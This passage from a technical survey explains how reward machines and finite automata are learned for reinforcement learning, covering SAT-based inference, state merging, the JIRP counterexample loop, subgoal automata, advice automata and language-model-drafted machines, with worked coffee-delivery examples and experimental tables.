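If the positive strings are *co* and *oco* and the negative string is *o*, the tree has six nodes: $\varepsilon$, $o$, $c$, $co$, $oc$ and $oco$. The program works backwards from the leaves. It merges $co$ and $oco$ because both are accepting and nothing follows them. This leaves $c$ and $oc$, both unlabelled, with the same single successor, so the program merges them too. The four remaining nodes accept and reject exactly the strings in the sample, so any generalisation is left to the solver.

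The program doesn't have to build the full tree, which can exhaust the memory before the solver starts. If it reads the strings in dictionary order, it can tell that a branch is complete when the next string departs from it, and it can merge the finished nodes immediately.

Merging nodes restricts which clauses the formula can use. Since $c$ and $oc$ share a node, and the final DFA may send them to different states, the formula must let one node correspond to several states. The reward machine formula's clauses allow this because they only propagate states forward along the transitions. Heule and Verwer's clauses derive each transition from the states of two nodes, so with several states per node they could force transitions that no string takes. The formula must also drop the redundant clause that each node has at most one state.

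The reduction in size depends on the sample. On strings from a structured problem with six symbols and length 10, the tree had 20,689,546 nodes and the merged automaton had 2,533. On random strings from DFAs with 16 states, the tree averaged 2,196 nodes and the merged automaton 726. Dell'Erba and colleagues compared their tool with two others on random problems with two symbols and 50 strings per state. They ran 100 problems of each size, with a limit of 20 minutes per run, and used the same SAT solver for all the tools. DFA-Inductor is the program by Ulyantsev and colleagues. The table gives the mean time, counting unfinished runs as 1,200 seconds, and the share of problems solved.

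| States | DFA-Inductor | DFA-Identify | DFAMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.6 s, 100% | 9.7 s, 100% | 1.3 s, 100% |
| 10 | 51 s, 100% | 45 s, 100% | 17 s, 100% |
| 12 | 400 s, 96% | 374 s, 99% | 162 s, 100% |
| 14 | 1,126 s, 19% | 1,100 s, 23% | 861 s, 69% |
| 16 | 1,188 s, 1% | 1,185 s, 3% | 1,164 s, 5% |

DFAMiner is roughly three times as fast in the middle of this range. Between 10 and 13 states, each additional state multiplies its average time by about three, so the speedup lets it handle about one more state in the same time. A newer version of DFA-Inductor with tighter symmetry breaking was usually slower than DFAMiner, but it solved a few 14-state problems on which DFAMiner ran out of time. The two remedies address different parts of the formula, and a program could use both.

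The same idea applies to rewards as well as acceptance, so two prefixes in a reward machine sample could share a node if the same labels follow both with the same rewards.

*Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to learning several small DFAs at once, where a string is accepted only if all of them accept it. The fully merged automaton doesn't work here because different DFAs may reject different strings. If two rejected strings share a node, the formula can't show which DFA rejects which, and in experiments the solver returned answers that contradicted the sample. Meng and colleagues therefore merge only nodes that can't lead to a rejected string. On one sample this left 443,763 of 3,369,694 nodes, compared with 747 for DFAMiner.

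On problems that took both programs at least five seconds, the new version was between 1.4 and 80 times as fast as the prefix-tree version. With four symbols and six DFAs, the prefix-tree version ran out of memory on 978 of 1,090 problems, while the new version solved all but one.

### Adding traces only when they matter

Many traces are redundant. Once the formula contains *o* with reward 0 and *co* with rewards 0, 1, another hundred trips to the office may all fit the machine the solver has already found. So a learner can start with a few traces and add others only when the current machine predicts their rewards incorrectly.

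Suppose the sample consists of *o*, *co*, *oco*, *cco* and *ooocco*, with a reward only for the delivery at the end. These strings have 13 distinct prefixes. The learner begins with *co* alone, and the solver returns a single state that rewards every visit to the office. The trace *o*, which earns no reward, contradicts this, so it is added to the formula, and one state is no longer enough. If the solver now returns the two-state machine from the previous section, that machine also reproduces the other three traces, and the search ends with only 4 prefixes in the formula. If the solver had instead sent $c$ from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, *cco* would have contradicted that machine and been added to the formula next.

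The result is as good as if the learner had used the whole sample at once. Any machine that fits all the traces also fits the ones in the formula, so if those need at least two states, the full sample does too. The search must end because every round adds at least one trace. With long traces, the formula can be even smaller because the learner needs to add only the part up to the first wrong reward. If a machine first fails at step 12 of a 10,000-step trace, the first 12 steps are enough to exclude it. In the worst case, the whole sample ends up in the formula, and the learner has solved many formulas instead of one.

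The solver can also keep what it has already derived when a new trace arrives, because the trace only adds clauses. When $k$ increases, the clauses that list the possible next states change, so earlier deductions may no longer hold. Ulyantsev and colleagues measured the benefit of keeping the solver's state on a related task, listing every smallest DFA for a sample, where each DFA found adds one clause that rules it out. With 12 states and 60 strings, a solver that kept its state took 63 seconds on average, compared with 2,051 seconds for one that restarted each time.

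Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko developed an incremental method of this kind for finding minimal DFAs. Dell'Erba and colleagues object that its implementation relies heavily on one solver, MiniSAT. They prefer to treat the solver as a replaceable part, so that their tool benefits whenever solvers improve.

### How far exact methods reach

Reported size limits for learning random DFAs differ. With breadth-first numbering, Ulyantsev and colleagues solved at least half of their 20-state problems, the largest they tried, within an hour. DFAMiner solved only 5 per cent of its 16-state problems in 20 minutes. The time limits, solvers and computers differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

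The largest sample comes from parity games, two-player games on a graph with numbered nodes, in which the highest number that keeps recurring decides the winner. Dell'Erba and colleagues found a minimal DFA with nine states for 4.4 billion positive and 38.9 billion negative strings of length 15. The merged automaton for all these strings had only 4,348 states. They also used extra clauses specific to parity games, and by then generating the strings took more effort than solving the formula. A sample of this size from an ordinary task would probably not compress nearly as well.

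Most machines in reinforcement learning tasks are far below these limits. DFAMiner learned an eight-state DFA over two symbols from 400 strings in just over a second. But a reward machine learner has to solve a new formula whenever its hypothesis fails, and it may have hundreds of labels instead of two. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that SAT solving "still does not scale to large problems", so they used state merging in their experiments.

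### Merging states without a solver

RPNI, an algorithm that José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992, merges states greedily instead of searching. It builds the prefix tree, then goes through the nodes from the root outwards and tries to merge each one with a state it has already accepted. If two merged nodes have successors on the same symbol, those successors must merge too, and so on down the tree. RPNI permanently keeps the first merge that causes no contradiction. A node that cannot merge with any accepted state becomes a new state. The reward machine version, RPNI-RM, works the same way but looks for contradictions between rewards instead of between accepting and rejecting nodes. Dell'Erba and colleagues give this kind of merging a worst-case running time cubic in the number of distinct prefixes.

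The algorithm is fast because it never reconsiders a merge, but for the same reason it can miss the smallest machine. This can happen with just two traces from the coffee task, *o* with reward 0 and *cooco* with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

The node $c$ cannot merge with the root, because $o$ earns 1 after $c$ and 0 at the start, so it becomes a second state. The node $o$ has no successors and merges with the root without trouble. From now on the machine stays in its initial state on $o$. Next comes $co$. It can't merge with $c$, since the next $o$ earns 0. Merging it with the root fails too: the next $o$ would leave the machine in the initial state, and the remaining *co* would then have to earn 1, where the trace has 0. So $co$ becomes a third state, and the finished machine has three. But two are enough:

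| State | On $c$ | On $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (initial) | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | go to $u_1$, reward 0 |
| $u_1$ | go to $u_0$, reward 0 | go to $u_0$, reward 1 |

To find this machine, RPNI would have had to merge the node $o$ with $c$ instead of the root, and when it made that choice nothing in the sample counted against the root. (The smaller machine is still wrong about coffee, since it rewards the second of two office visits without any.)

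Evidence-driven state merging improves on the fixed order by preferring merges that more examples support. Ulyantsev and colleagues note that it tied for first place in the Abbadingo competition on learning DFAs, but it is still greedy and can stop at a machine that is too large.

Merging does find the minimal machine when given the right sample. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts RPNI to machines with two kinds of input and guarantees a minimal result if the sample is "structure complete", a condition on how thoroughly the sample covers the target machine. The learner usually cannot check this condition, because the target is unknown. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) describes a similar problem with an algorithm for automata whose transitions test data values. A sample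 of polynomial size would guarantee the right answer, but nothing ensures that the recorded data contain it. For example, an agent that always takes the same route to the coffee station can record thousands of traces without producing the one that would prevent a bad merge.

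## The counterexample loop when rewards are observed

Xu and colleagues call their method JIRP, for joint inference of reward machines and policies. The agent collects its own sample by using its current hypothesis machine to act and keeping the traces that contradict it.

### One episode of JIRP

JIRP starts with some hypothesis machine, one value function $q^u$ for each of its states, and an empty sample $X$. Each episode then has four steps:

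1. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and tracks the hypothesis machine's current state $u$. It usually takes the action that $q^u$ rates highest, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one.
2. After every step, the algorithm updates all the value functions. For the current state $u$ it uses the reward the agent actually received. For the other states it uses the reward that the hypothesis machine predicts.
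3. At the end of the episode, the algorithm runs the hypothesis machine on the recorded labels and compares its outputs with the recorded rewards.
4. If they differ anywhere, the trace is a counterexample. The algorithm adds it to $X$, infers a new minimal machine consistent with $X$ and resets the value functions. Otherwise it keeps the machine.

The sample therefore contains only counterexamples. A later machine may contradict a trace that JIRP discarded, and the agent then has to produce that trace again. JIRP never removes a trace from $X$, so it depends on correct labels and noiseless rewards.

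### The loop on the coffee task

Suppose the first hypothesis machine has one state and never gives a reward. The agent's early visits to the office without coffee agree with it, so JIRP discards them. Then the agent happens to fetch coffee before it enters the office, which produces the trace $t_2$ (*co* with rewards 0, 1), but the machine predicted 0, 0. The smallest machine consistent with $t_2$ has one state and rewards every visit to the office. The next visit without coffee, $t_1$ (*o* with reward 0), contradicts this machine, so this time JIRP stores it.

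Together, $t_1$ and $t_2$ require two states and leave four table entries undetermined. The solver could return the machine from the earlier example, which rewards every office visit after the first coffee. Suppose it instead returns one that resets after each delivery. The table shows this machine and the two that follow it, with the next state and reward in each cell.

| State and label | Resetting machine (fits $t_1$, $t_2$) | Toggling machine (fits $t_1$, $t_2$, $t_4$) | True machine (fits all four) |
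|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ on $c$ | $u_1$, 0 | $u_1$, 0 | $u_1$, 0 |
| $u_0$ on $o$ | $u_0$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 |
| $u_1$ on $c$ | $u_1$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 | $u_1$, 0 |
| $u_1$ on $o$ | $u_0$, 1 | $u_1$, 1 | $u_2$, 1 |
| $u_2$ on $c$ | – | – | $u_2$, 0 |
| $u_2$ on $o$ | – | – | $u_2$, 0 |

In the task the resetting machine describes, each delivery of a fresh coffee earns another reward. The agent follows the machine's value functions, so it returns to the coffee station after the first delivery and produces $t_4$, the string *coco*. The machine predicts rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1, but the agent receives 0, 1, 0, 0.

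With $t_4$ in the sample, the formula for two states has 28 variables, and the traces now determine every entry in the table except the next state for $o$ in $u_0$. As before, $c$ must lead from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and $u_1$ must give a reward on $o$. The machine must stay in $u_1$ on $o$, because if it returned to $u_0$, the second $c$ would lead to $u_1$ again and the last $o$ of $t_4$ would earn 1 instead of 0. For the last $o$ to earn 0, the second $c$ must take the machine from $u_1$ back to $u_0$.

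In the resulting toggling machine, every office visit after the first coffee earns a reward until a second coffee cancels the first. An agent that follows this machine leaves the office and immediately re-enters, which produces $t_3$, the string *coo*. The machine predicts rewards of 0, 1, 1, but the agent receives 0, 1, 0. Filling the open entry differently would not correct the prediction, because the machine never reads $o$ in $u_0$ when it processes $t_3$.

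No two-state machine can now fit all the traces. To fit $t_3$, the machine must leave $u_1$ on $o$, or the second visit would earn another reward, but to fit $t_4$, it must stay in $u_1$ on $o$. The solver proves the 30-variable formula for $k=2$ unsatisfiable and moves on to $k=3$. The four traces have seven distinct prefixes ($\varepsilon$, $o$, $c$, $co$, $coc$, $coco$ and $coo$), so the new formula has $18+12+21=51$ variables. The true machine is one of its solutions.

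If $u_1$ is the state after the first coffee, 108 different three-state tables fit the four traces. (The grid also has 108 cells, but this is a coincidence.) In one of these tables, entering the office before fetching coffee leads to $u_2$, and a later delivery earns no reward. The trace *oco* with rewards 0, 0, 1 contradicts this table. Adding *cco*, *ooco*, *cocco* and *cooco* with their true rewards to the first four traces would leave the true machine as the only solution.

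The agent found $t_3$ and $t_4$ quickly because both two-state machines predicted too much reward. Its policy pursued that reward and so tested the incorrect entries. A machine that predicts too little reward is harder to correct. The first hypothesis never predicted a reward, so the value functions did not favor getting coffee and then going to the office, and the agent had to find that sequence by chance.

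### Fewer inferences and less relearning

Solving a new formula after every failed episode takes time, and resetting the value functions discards everything the agent has learned about moving around the grid. Xu and colleagues made two changes to reduce both problems.

The first is to handle counterexamples in batches. The algorithm puts them in a separate set and infers a new machine only once every $N$ episodes, if that set isn't empty. In the meantime the agent keeps acting on a machine already known to be wrong, but each inference uses more evidence. Suppose the agent, still following the resetting machine, produces both *coco* and *cooco* in one batch. The resetting machine predicts a second reward on both, so both are counterexamples. Together they rule out two-state machines, so the algorithm never has to try the toggling machine.

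The second change is to transfer value functions from the old machine to the new one. A state of the old machine is equivalent to a state of the new one if the machines, started from those states, give the same rewards on every label sequence. Xu and colleagues proved that equivalent states have the same optimal values, so a new state can reuse the value function of an equivalent old state. For example, suppose the solver returned the three-state machine in which an early office visit spoils the delivery, and *oco* then led it to the true machine. State $u_1$ of the old machine is equivalent to $u_1$ of the new one, and the same holds for $u_2$. The agent therefore keeps what it has learned about carrying coffee to the office and relearns only the values for $u_0$.

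This kind of transfer often carries over little. The initial states of two successive machines are never equivalent, because the new machine fits the counterexample and the old one does not. No state of the resetting, toggling or true machine is equivalent to a state of either of the others, so the agent would start learning from scratch both times the machine changed.

### Why the loop ends with a correct machine

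Both changes preserve JIRP's convergence guarantee. The proof starts with the earlier argument from minimality. The hypothesis machine is never larger than the true one, and the algorithm never reuses a machine it has rejected, so it eventually stops changing machines.

The second part shows that this last machine is correct. Suppose it gave a wrong reward on some attainable label sequence. The agent sometimes acts at random, so at every step it takes each available action with probability at least $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of actions. Every attainable sequence that fits into an episode therefore has a positive probability in each episode, and over infinitely many episodes the agent produces it with probability 1. The sequence would then be a new counterexample, and the machine would not be the last. Once the machine stops changing, Q-learning works on a fixed problem with a Markovian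 reward, for which it is known to converge.

This argument requires episodes long enough to contain a counterexample. Xu and colleagues proved that a length of

$$2^{|\mathcal{M}|+1}(|\mathcal{A}|+1)-1$$

steps is sufficient, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environment states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of states in the true machine. The exponential comes from describing which label sequences are attainable. Many routes produce the same labels, so an automaton that reads only labels may have to track the set of cells where the agent could be, and $|\mathcal{M}|$ cells have $2^{|\mathcal{M}|}$ subsets. Combining this automaton with the DFA for a reward machine gives at most $2^{|\mathcal{M}|}(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$ states. Two DFAs that differ always disagree on some string shorter than their combined number of states, which gives the formula.

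The coffee task has 108 cells and three machine states, so the required episode length is $2^{111}-1$, or about $2.6\times10^{33}$ steps. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps.

The actual requirement is much lower. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, show that the number of environment states times the numbers of states in the two machines is enough. Take the shortest run on which the hypothesis machine and the true machine disagree, and write down the environment state and both machine states before each step. If the same triple appeared twice, someone could cut out the steps in between. The shortened run would still be possible in the environment and the machines would still disagree at its end, so the original run was not the shortest. The number of triples therefore limits the length. (They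 credit a 2021 paper by Daniel Neider and co-authors with an earlier polynomial bound for reward machines.)

For the coffee task this gives a limit of $108\times3\times3=972$ steps, so episodes of 1,000 steps are long enough. Xu and colleagues also used a grid of 21 by 21 cells with episodes of 400 steps, which is well below the limit of 1,764 steps for even a pair of two-state machines. A counterexample may still be much shorter than the limit, as *coco* is.

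The theorem also gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and there are four actions, the proof guarantees a probability of 0.025 for any particular move. If a counterexample requires ten specific moves that the current policy would not choose, the guaranteed probability of finding it is about $10^{-16}$ per episode.

### JIRP in three settings

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in three simulated settings, with ten independent runs for each task. In the first, a vehicle has to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. At intersections, it must stop for exactly one step if it is on an ordinary road and must not stop if it is on a priority road. The second setting, the office grid, had four tasks, including coffee delivery and a longer one that visits the office, the coffee station, the office again and then the mail room. The third, modelled on Minecraft,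 had four tasks, such as collecting wood and then using a toolshed.

| Setting | Steps per episode | JIRP reached optimal policies within | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 100 | 100,000 steps | reward near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

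One baseline was Q-learning with an extra bit for each kind of event to record whether that event had occurred. The other was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level controller chose the next event to aim for and neural networks chose the moves.

These are large differences, but the baselines were weak for tasks of this kind. One bit per event cannot record order. Both bits are set after *oc* and after *co*, but the agent still has to deliver its coffee after *oc* and has already delivered it after *co*. The experiments also included no agent with a correct hand-written machine, so they don't show how much time the agent lost by having to learn its own.

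Xu and colleagues ran their experiments with state merging (RPNI-RM) instead of the SAT solver. The convergence theorem does not cover state merging, but the loop still worked well. In a typical run of the vehicle task, the final machine had a different structure from the true one but gave the same rewards on every attainable label sequence.

### Goal, dead end or unfinished

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar loop in the same year. Its method, ISA, learns from the outcome of a trace instead of a reward at every step. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) describes ISA in full.

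A subgoal automaton has an initial state $u_0$, an accepting state $u_A$ for success and a rejecting state $u_R$ for failure. It can never leave $u_A$ or $u_R$. Its other transitions have guards such as "coffee and not office", and it stays where it is when no guard holds. Each recorded trace $w$ is one of three kinds, and each kind restricts where the automaton may end. In the notation of the reward machine formula, the constraints would be:

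- if $w$ reached the goal, the automaton must end in $u_A$, so $\lnot x(w,p)$ for every $p\neq u_A$;
- if $w$ hit a dead end, the automaton must end in $u_R$, so $\lnot x(w,p)$ for every $p\neq u_R$;
- if $w$ was still unfinished, the automaton must end in neither, so $\lnot x(w,u_A)$ and $\lnot x(w,u_R)$.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues write these conditions as a logic program and give it to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, which searches for the smallest set of transition rules that satisfies the conditions.

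A plain DFA sample would treat dead ends and unfinished traces alike, as strings to reject. ISA distinguishes them because the agent should keep going after an unfinished trace but has nothing left to gain after a dead end. An unfinished trace also constrains all of its prefixes, because if the automaton had entered $u_A$ or $u_R$ at any earlier step, it would still be there at the end.

A goal trace constrains the automaton less at earlier steps. An automaton that moves to $u_A$ as soon as the agent fetches coffee also ends in $u_A$ on *co*, so it fits that goal trace. ISA detects this mistake because it compares the automaton with the environment after every step instead of at the end of the episode. When the agent fetches coffee, the automaton is in $u_A$ although the task isn't finished. ISA stores *c* as an unfinished trace, ends the episode and learns a new automaton. If no automaton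 with the current number of states fits the traces, ISA adds a state and tries again.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proved that this process relearns the automaton only finitely many times if the target automaton is in the search space. They tested it on sets of randomly generated grids so that the automaton would fit the task rather than one map. In one of their example grids, the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee station, so an agent trained only on that grid would learn that reaching the office is enough.

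The table gives averages over 20 runs for one version of the agent. The time is the total ILASP needed per run, and the examples are the counterexamples used to learn the final automaton. The first three tasks use the office grid, and the others use a larger crafting grid.

| Task | States | Examples | Learning time | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 4 | 8.7 | 0.4 s | 0 |
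| Deliver coffee and mail | 6 | 29.0 | 19 s | 0 |
| Visit four places in order | 6 | 54.9 | 163 s | 0 |
| Get gold | 6 | 30.6 | 61 s | 0 |
| Make an axe | 7 | 46.6 | 2,990 s | 4 |
| Get a gem | 8 | 116.8 | 6,179 s | 9 |

(Coffee takes four states here because stepping on a decoration is a dead end.)

Few traces were enough, but the learning time grew steeply. The averages exclude runs that timed out because a single search took more than two hours, so the last two times are too low. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also made the search easier by excluding cycles and allowing only one transition from any state to any other. When learning finished in time, the agents did about as well as agents with a hand-written automaton.

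The effect of relearning also depended on the kind of agent. One agent had a value function per automaton state, as in JIRP, and reset all of them whenever the automaton changed. Another learned a separate policy for each guard, such as "reach the coffee station", and a controller that chose among them. After a change it kept every guard's policy and relearned only the controller, so it recovered faster. However, it may never find the best overall route, because it trains each policy only to satisfy its own guard. If there are two coffee stations, for example, it may learn to go to the nearer one even when the other is closer to the office.

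### When the hidden pattern changes the environment

In September 2026, Corazza and colleagues applied the SAT-based loop to a different problem, in which the reward is Markovian but a hidden sequence of events permanently changes how the environment behaves. They call the method TCIRL, for temporal-causal inference for reinforcement learning.

In the main example, an agent treats a patient by moving around a 5 by 5 grid with four gene sites and a medicine cell. At first, the patient's symptom level rises by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Once the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, the level falls with the same probability instead. Medicine lowers the level immediately but has side effects, and a second dose given too soon ends the episode. The agent sees the symptoms but not whether the patient is in the rising or the falling phase.

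TCIRL learns a DFA that accepts a label sequence if the switch has already happened. The agent receives no direct signal of the switch, so the user has to supply two markers, which are events that can occur in only one phase. Symptoms can rise only before the switch and can fall without medicine only after it. An episode is a counterexample if the DFA accepts the events so far and symptoms then rise, or if it rejects them and symptoms then fall without medicine.

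The SAT formula uses the same variables as the one for ordinary DFAs. For every prefix $w$ that comes just before a marker, it requires the state after $w$ to be rejecting or accepting, whichever the marker shows. One further set of clauses makes the switch permanent:

$$f(p)\land d(p,\ell,q)\rightarrow f(q).$$

These clauses let a single marker constrain many prefixes. If the symptoms rise at step 30, the DFA must reject the events up to that point and every shorter prefix. TCIRL still has less evidence than JIRP, because an episode may contain no marker, while JIRP observes a reward at every step.

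Corazza and colleagues proved that the DFA converges with probability 1 to one that identifies the phase correctly throughout an episode. The proof assumes that no marker ever occurs in the wrong phase, that each wrong DFA conflicts with some possible episode, and that episodes are long enough. For the patient task, with 2,500 combinations of position, symptoms and side effects and a five-state DFA, their general bound on the required length is about 62,500 steps. The experiments used episodes of 100 steps, so the bound does not show that the theorem covers them.

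In practice, 100 steps were enough. Corazza and colleagues trained 50 agents for 500,000 steps each, and all of them learned the correct five-state DFA. They also tested a road with three traffic lights, where the agent has to avoid a certain rhythm of light changes that attracts more traffic. There, all 50 agents learned a seven-state DFA that correctly identified the phase until the end of every episode.

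With these automata, the agents scored 83.6 in the patient task and 64.2 in traffic, almost the same as the 83.7 and 64.3 scored by agents that knew the correct DFA from the start. Q-learning without any memory of events scored 32.0 and 21.2. The comparison with agents that knew the DFA, which the JIRP experiments lacked, shows how much an agent loses by having to learn the automaton, and this loss was negligible by the end of training.

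Batching counterexamples also saved work in the experiments. In the patient task, each agent collected about 75 counterexamples on average, but the solver ran only 2.2 times because the program checked for new counterexamples once every 10,000 steps. In the traffic task, the solver ran 4.6 times for about 35 counterexamples.

TCIRL transfers value functions more loosely than JIRP. It runs every prefix in the sample through the old and the new automaton, then gives each new state the values of the old state that shares the most prefixes with it. In the coffee task, this rule would transfer the values for $u_0$ and $u_1$ from the toggling machine to the true one, whereas JIRP's rule transfers nothing. Over the first 100,000 steps, transfer raised the average score by 15.5 points in the patient task and 4.5 in traffic. The agents without transfer also restarted their random exploration after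 each change, which may explain part of the difference. A variant that looked for equivalent states first, and used a shared label sequence when it found none, learned about as fast. All the versions ended within a point of each other.

TCIRL needs more prior knowledge than JIRP. Besides the markers, the user specified which events could matter to the hidden pattern. In the patient task, the user also declared that steps on unmarked cells never change the DFA's state. The method handles only a single permanent switch, so it could not learn a pattern that repeatedly turns an effect on and off.

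The traffic task is also weaker evidence for automata than it appears from the scores. A neural network that saw the last four observations scored only 46.1, but Corazza and colleagues found a fixed cycle of five actions that scores 63.2 and needs no more memory than those four observations. The network therefore had enough information to do nearly as well as TCIRL, but its training did not produce a policy that used it.

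## Adding prior knowledge and queries to the loop

In the loops described so far, the learner finds out about the reward only by acting on a wrong machine. In the coffee task, the learner needed four counterexamples to rule out machines with two states, and three of them mattered only because some visit to the office earned no reward. An engineer who knows that only the first delivery earns a reward could have told the learner this before it started.

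### Advice as a second automaton

In 2021, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, gave the user a way to do this. The user writes an advice DFA, which reads the same labels as the reward machine. If it rejects a label sequence, the last step of that sequence must not earn a positive reward. If it accepts the sequence, the last step may earn one but doesn't have to. A reward machine that always obeys this rule is compatible with the advice. (A second kind of advice DFA can restrict negative rewards in the same way.)

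For the coffee task, the advice "no reward before coffee" needs a two-state DFA. It starts in $h_0$, moves to the final state $h_1$ on the first $c$, and stays there.

The solver must find a machine that is compatible with the advice DFA on all label sequences, including those that no trace contains. There are infinitely many sequences but only finitely many pairs of a machine state $p$ and an advice state $h$, so the formula gets a new variable $y(p,h)$ for each pair. This variable must be true if some label sequence takes the machine to $p$ and the advice DFA to $h$.

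| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Both automata begin in their initial states | $y(u_0,h_0)$ |
| Both read the same labels | $y(p,h)\land d(p,\ell,q)\rightarrow y(q,h')$ for all $p,q$ and every advice transition from $h$ to $h'$ on $\ell$ |
| Rejected sequences earn no positive reward | $y(p,h)\rightarrow\lnot o(p,\ell,r)$ for every $r>0$ and all $p$, whenever $\ell$ takes the advice DFA from $h$ to a non-final state |

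A machine with $k$ states and an advice DFA with $m$ states need only $km$ extra variables, however many traces the sample contains.

Suppose the sample contains only $t_2$, the string *co* with rewards 0, 1. Without advice, one state is enough. With the two-state advice, $y(u_0,h_0)$ is true and the advice DFA stays in $h_0$ on $o$, so $o(u_0,o,1)$ must be false. A one-state machine needs that variable to be true to fit $t_2$, so the solver moves on to two states even without $t_1$ in the sample. The advice also fixes a transition that $t_1$ left open. If $o$ led from $u_0$ to $u_1$, the machine would reward the second *o* in *oo*, which the advice forbids, so $o$ must keep the machine in $u_0$.

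Stricter advice rules out more machines. A four-state DFA can accept a string only if it ends with the first delivery. With this advice and $t_2$ alone, no two-state machine fits, and only five three-state tables do. One is the true machine, and the other four give no reward for some deliveries. Adding the traces *oco* and *cco* with their true rewards rules out those four, so three traces determine the machine, compared with eight in the earlier example. The remaining errors are all missing rewards because this kind of advice can forbid a reward but never require one. As in JIRP, those are the errors an agent is slowest to find. Neider and colleagues left advice that requires rewards to future work.

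### When the advice is wrong

The algorithm, AdvisoRL, adds these clauses and one check to JIRP. If the agent earns a positive reward on a sequence that an advice DFA rejects, the DFA must be wrong. AdvisoRL then deletes the DFA, adds the trace to the sample and infers a new machine.

Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that the agent must report to the office before it fetches coffee. The advice DFA then rejects *co*, and AdvisoRL deletes the DFA the first time the agent delivers coffee directly and earns a reward. Until then, every hypothesis machine predicts no reward for the direct route, so the agent has to find it by chance. Advice that is too permissive never conflicts with a trace, so it stays in the formula and does no harm. AdvisoRL deletes a wrong DFA along with whatever was right in it, so several small pieces of advice are safer than one large one.

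Neider and colleagues proved that AdvisoRL still converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough. The required length also depends on the size of the largest advice DFA, because an episode must be long enough to reveal that a DFA is wrong. For the coffee task with the four-state advice, their bound is 3,456 steps.

They tested the method on an office grid where the agent has to visit *b*, *d*, *b* again and then *g*. Each advice DFA had the form "eventually *b*, then eventually *d*", and the DFAs differed in how much of the task they covered. The table gives medians over 30 runs, except for the number of inferences, which is a mean.

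| Advice | Training steps | Total solver time | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| *b* | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| *b, d* | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| *b, d, b* | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| *b, d, b, g* | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

The first row is JIRP with a SAT solver instead of state merging. The weakest advice in the table cut the solver's time by a factor of ten, and the full sequence by a factor of about 300. Advice that named only the final place, *g*, saved training steps but increased the solver's time, probably because the agent collected many more counterexamples. Neider and colleagues report that AdvisoRL quickly removed incorrect advice, but give no figures.

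Their second task shows a different use of advice. A taxi has to pick up a passenger at A and bring them to B, but the agent's state doesn't include where the passenger is. One label, *f*, means "at B with the passenger", which happens only on success. A machine that simply rewards *f* predicts every reward correctly, so no counterexample appears, and the agent never learned to do the task well. As in the cookie problem from the first section, the smallest machine that predicts the rewards gives the agent too little memory.

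The advice that helped was a DFA requiring the label *a*, "at A with no passenger there", at some point before a reward. In this environment the taxi cannot succeed without picking up the passenger at A, so the advice rules out no possible sequence. But the clauses also cover impossible sequences, and the machine needs another state to give no reward for *f* without an earlier *a*. That state records the pickup, and the agent reached the optimal reward with it.

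### A language model as the adviser

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues replaced the human adviser with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their program, LARL-RM, first prompts the model to answer as an expert on American traffic rules and list the steps of a task, such as a right turn at an intersection. In further prompts, it has the model express the steps in the available event predicates and then write states and transitions. This produces an advice DFA, which LARL-RM adds to the SAT formula in the usual way.

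When a rewarded trace contradicts the DFA, LARL-RM adds the trace's label sequence to the prompt and has the language model generate a new DFA. It does this only a fixed number of times and then learns without the model's advice. The convergence proof relies on this limit and makes no assumption about the quality of the model's answers, so convergence is guaranteed even if every DFA is wrong.

In one of the two driving tasks, the model's DFA required the car to pass a particular intersection, although the reward depended only on reaching the destination. After the counterexample, the model produced a DFA without this requirement. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that LARL-RM converged about 30 per cent faster than learning without a DFA. They also tested a version that never queries the model again, which could take longer than learning without advice when its DFA was wrong in the first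 task. The experiments show that the repair can work but not how reliably, because they had five runs per setting on two small tasks and no count of how often the first DFA was right.

### Drafting the whole machine

A language model can also write the reward machine itself. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write a machine, Python code for its labelling function and a short instruction for each state. Over several rounds, a second model criticises the draft and the first revises it. A person can replace the critic in any round.

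People intervened in three of the seven groups of tasks. In one, the draft had no transition for dropping a key after picking it up, so the machine would have kept treating the key as held. In another, the draft gave too few intermediate rewards to be useful. In the robot tasks, the rewards led the agent to grasp an object but never move it, so a person rescaled the rewards.

Another language model judged the drafts for 1,000 further tasks. Larger models wrote fully correct drafts more often, and at least one model was better at writing the reward machine than the labelling code. A judge model can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft, so its approval is weaker evidence than a comparison with known rewards.

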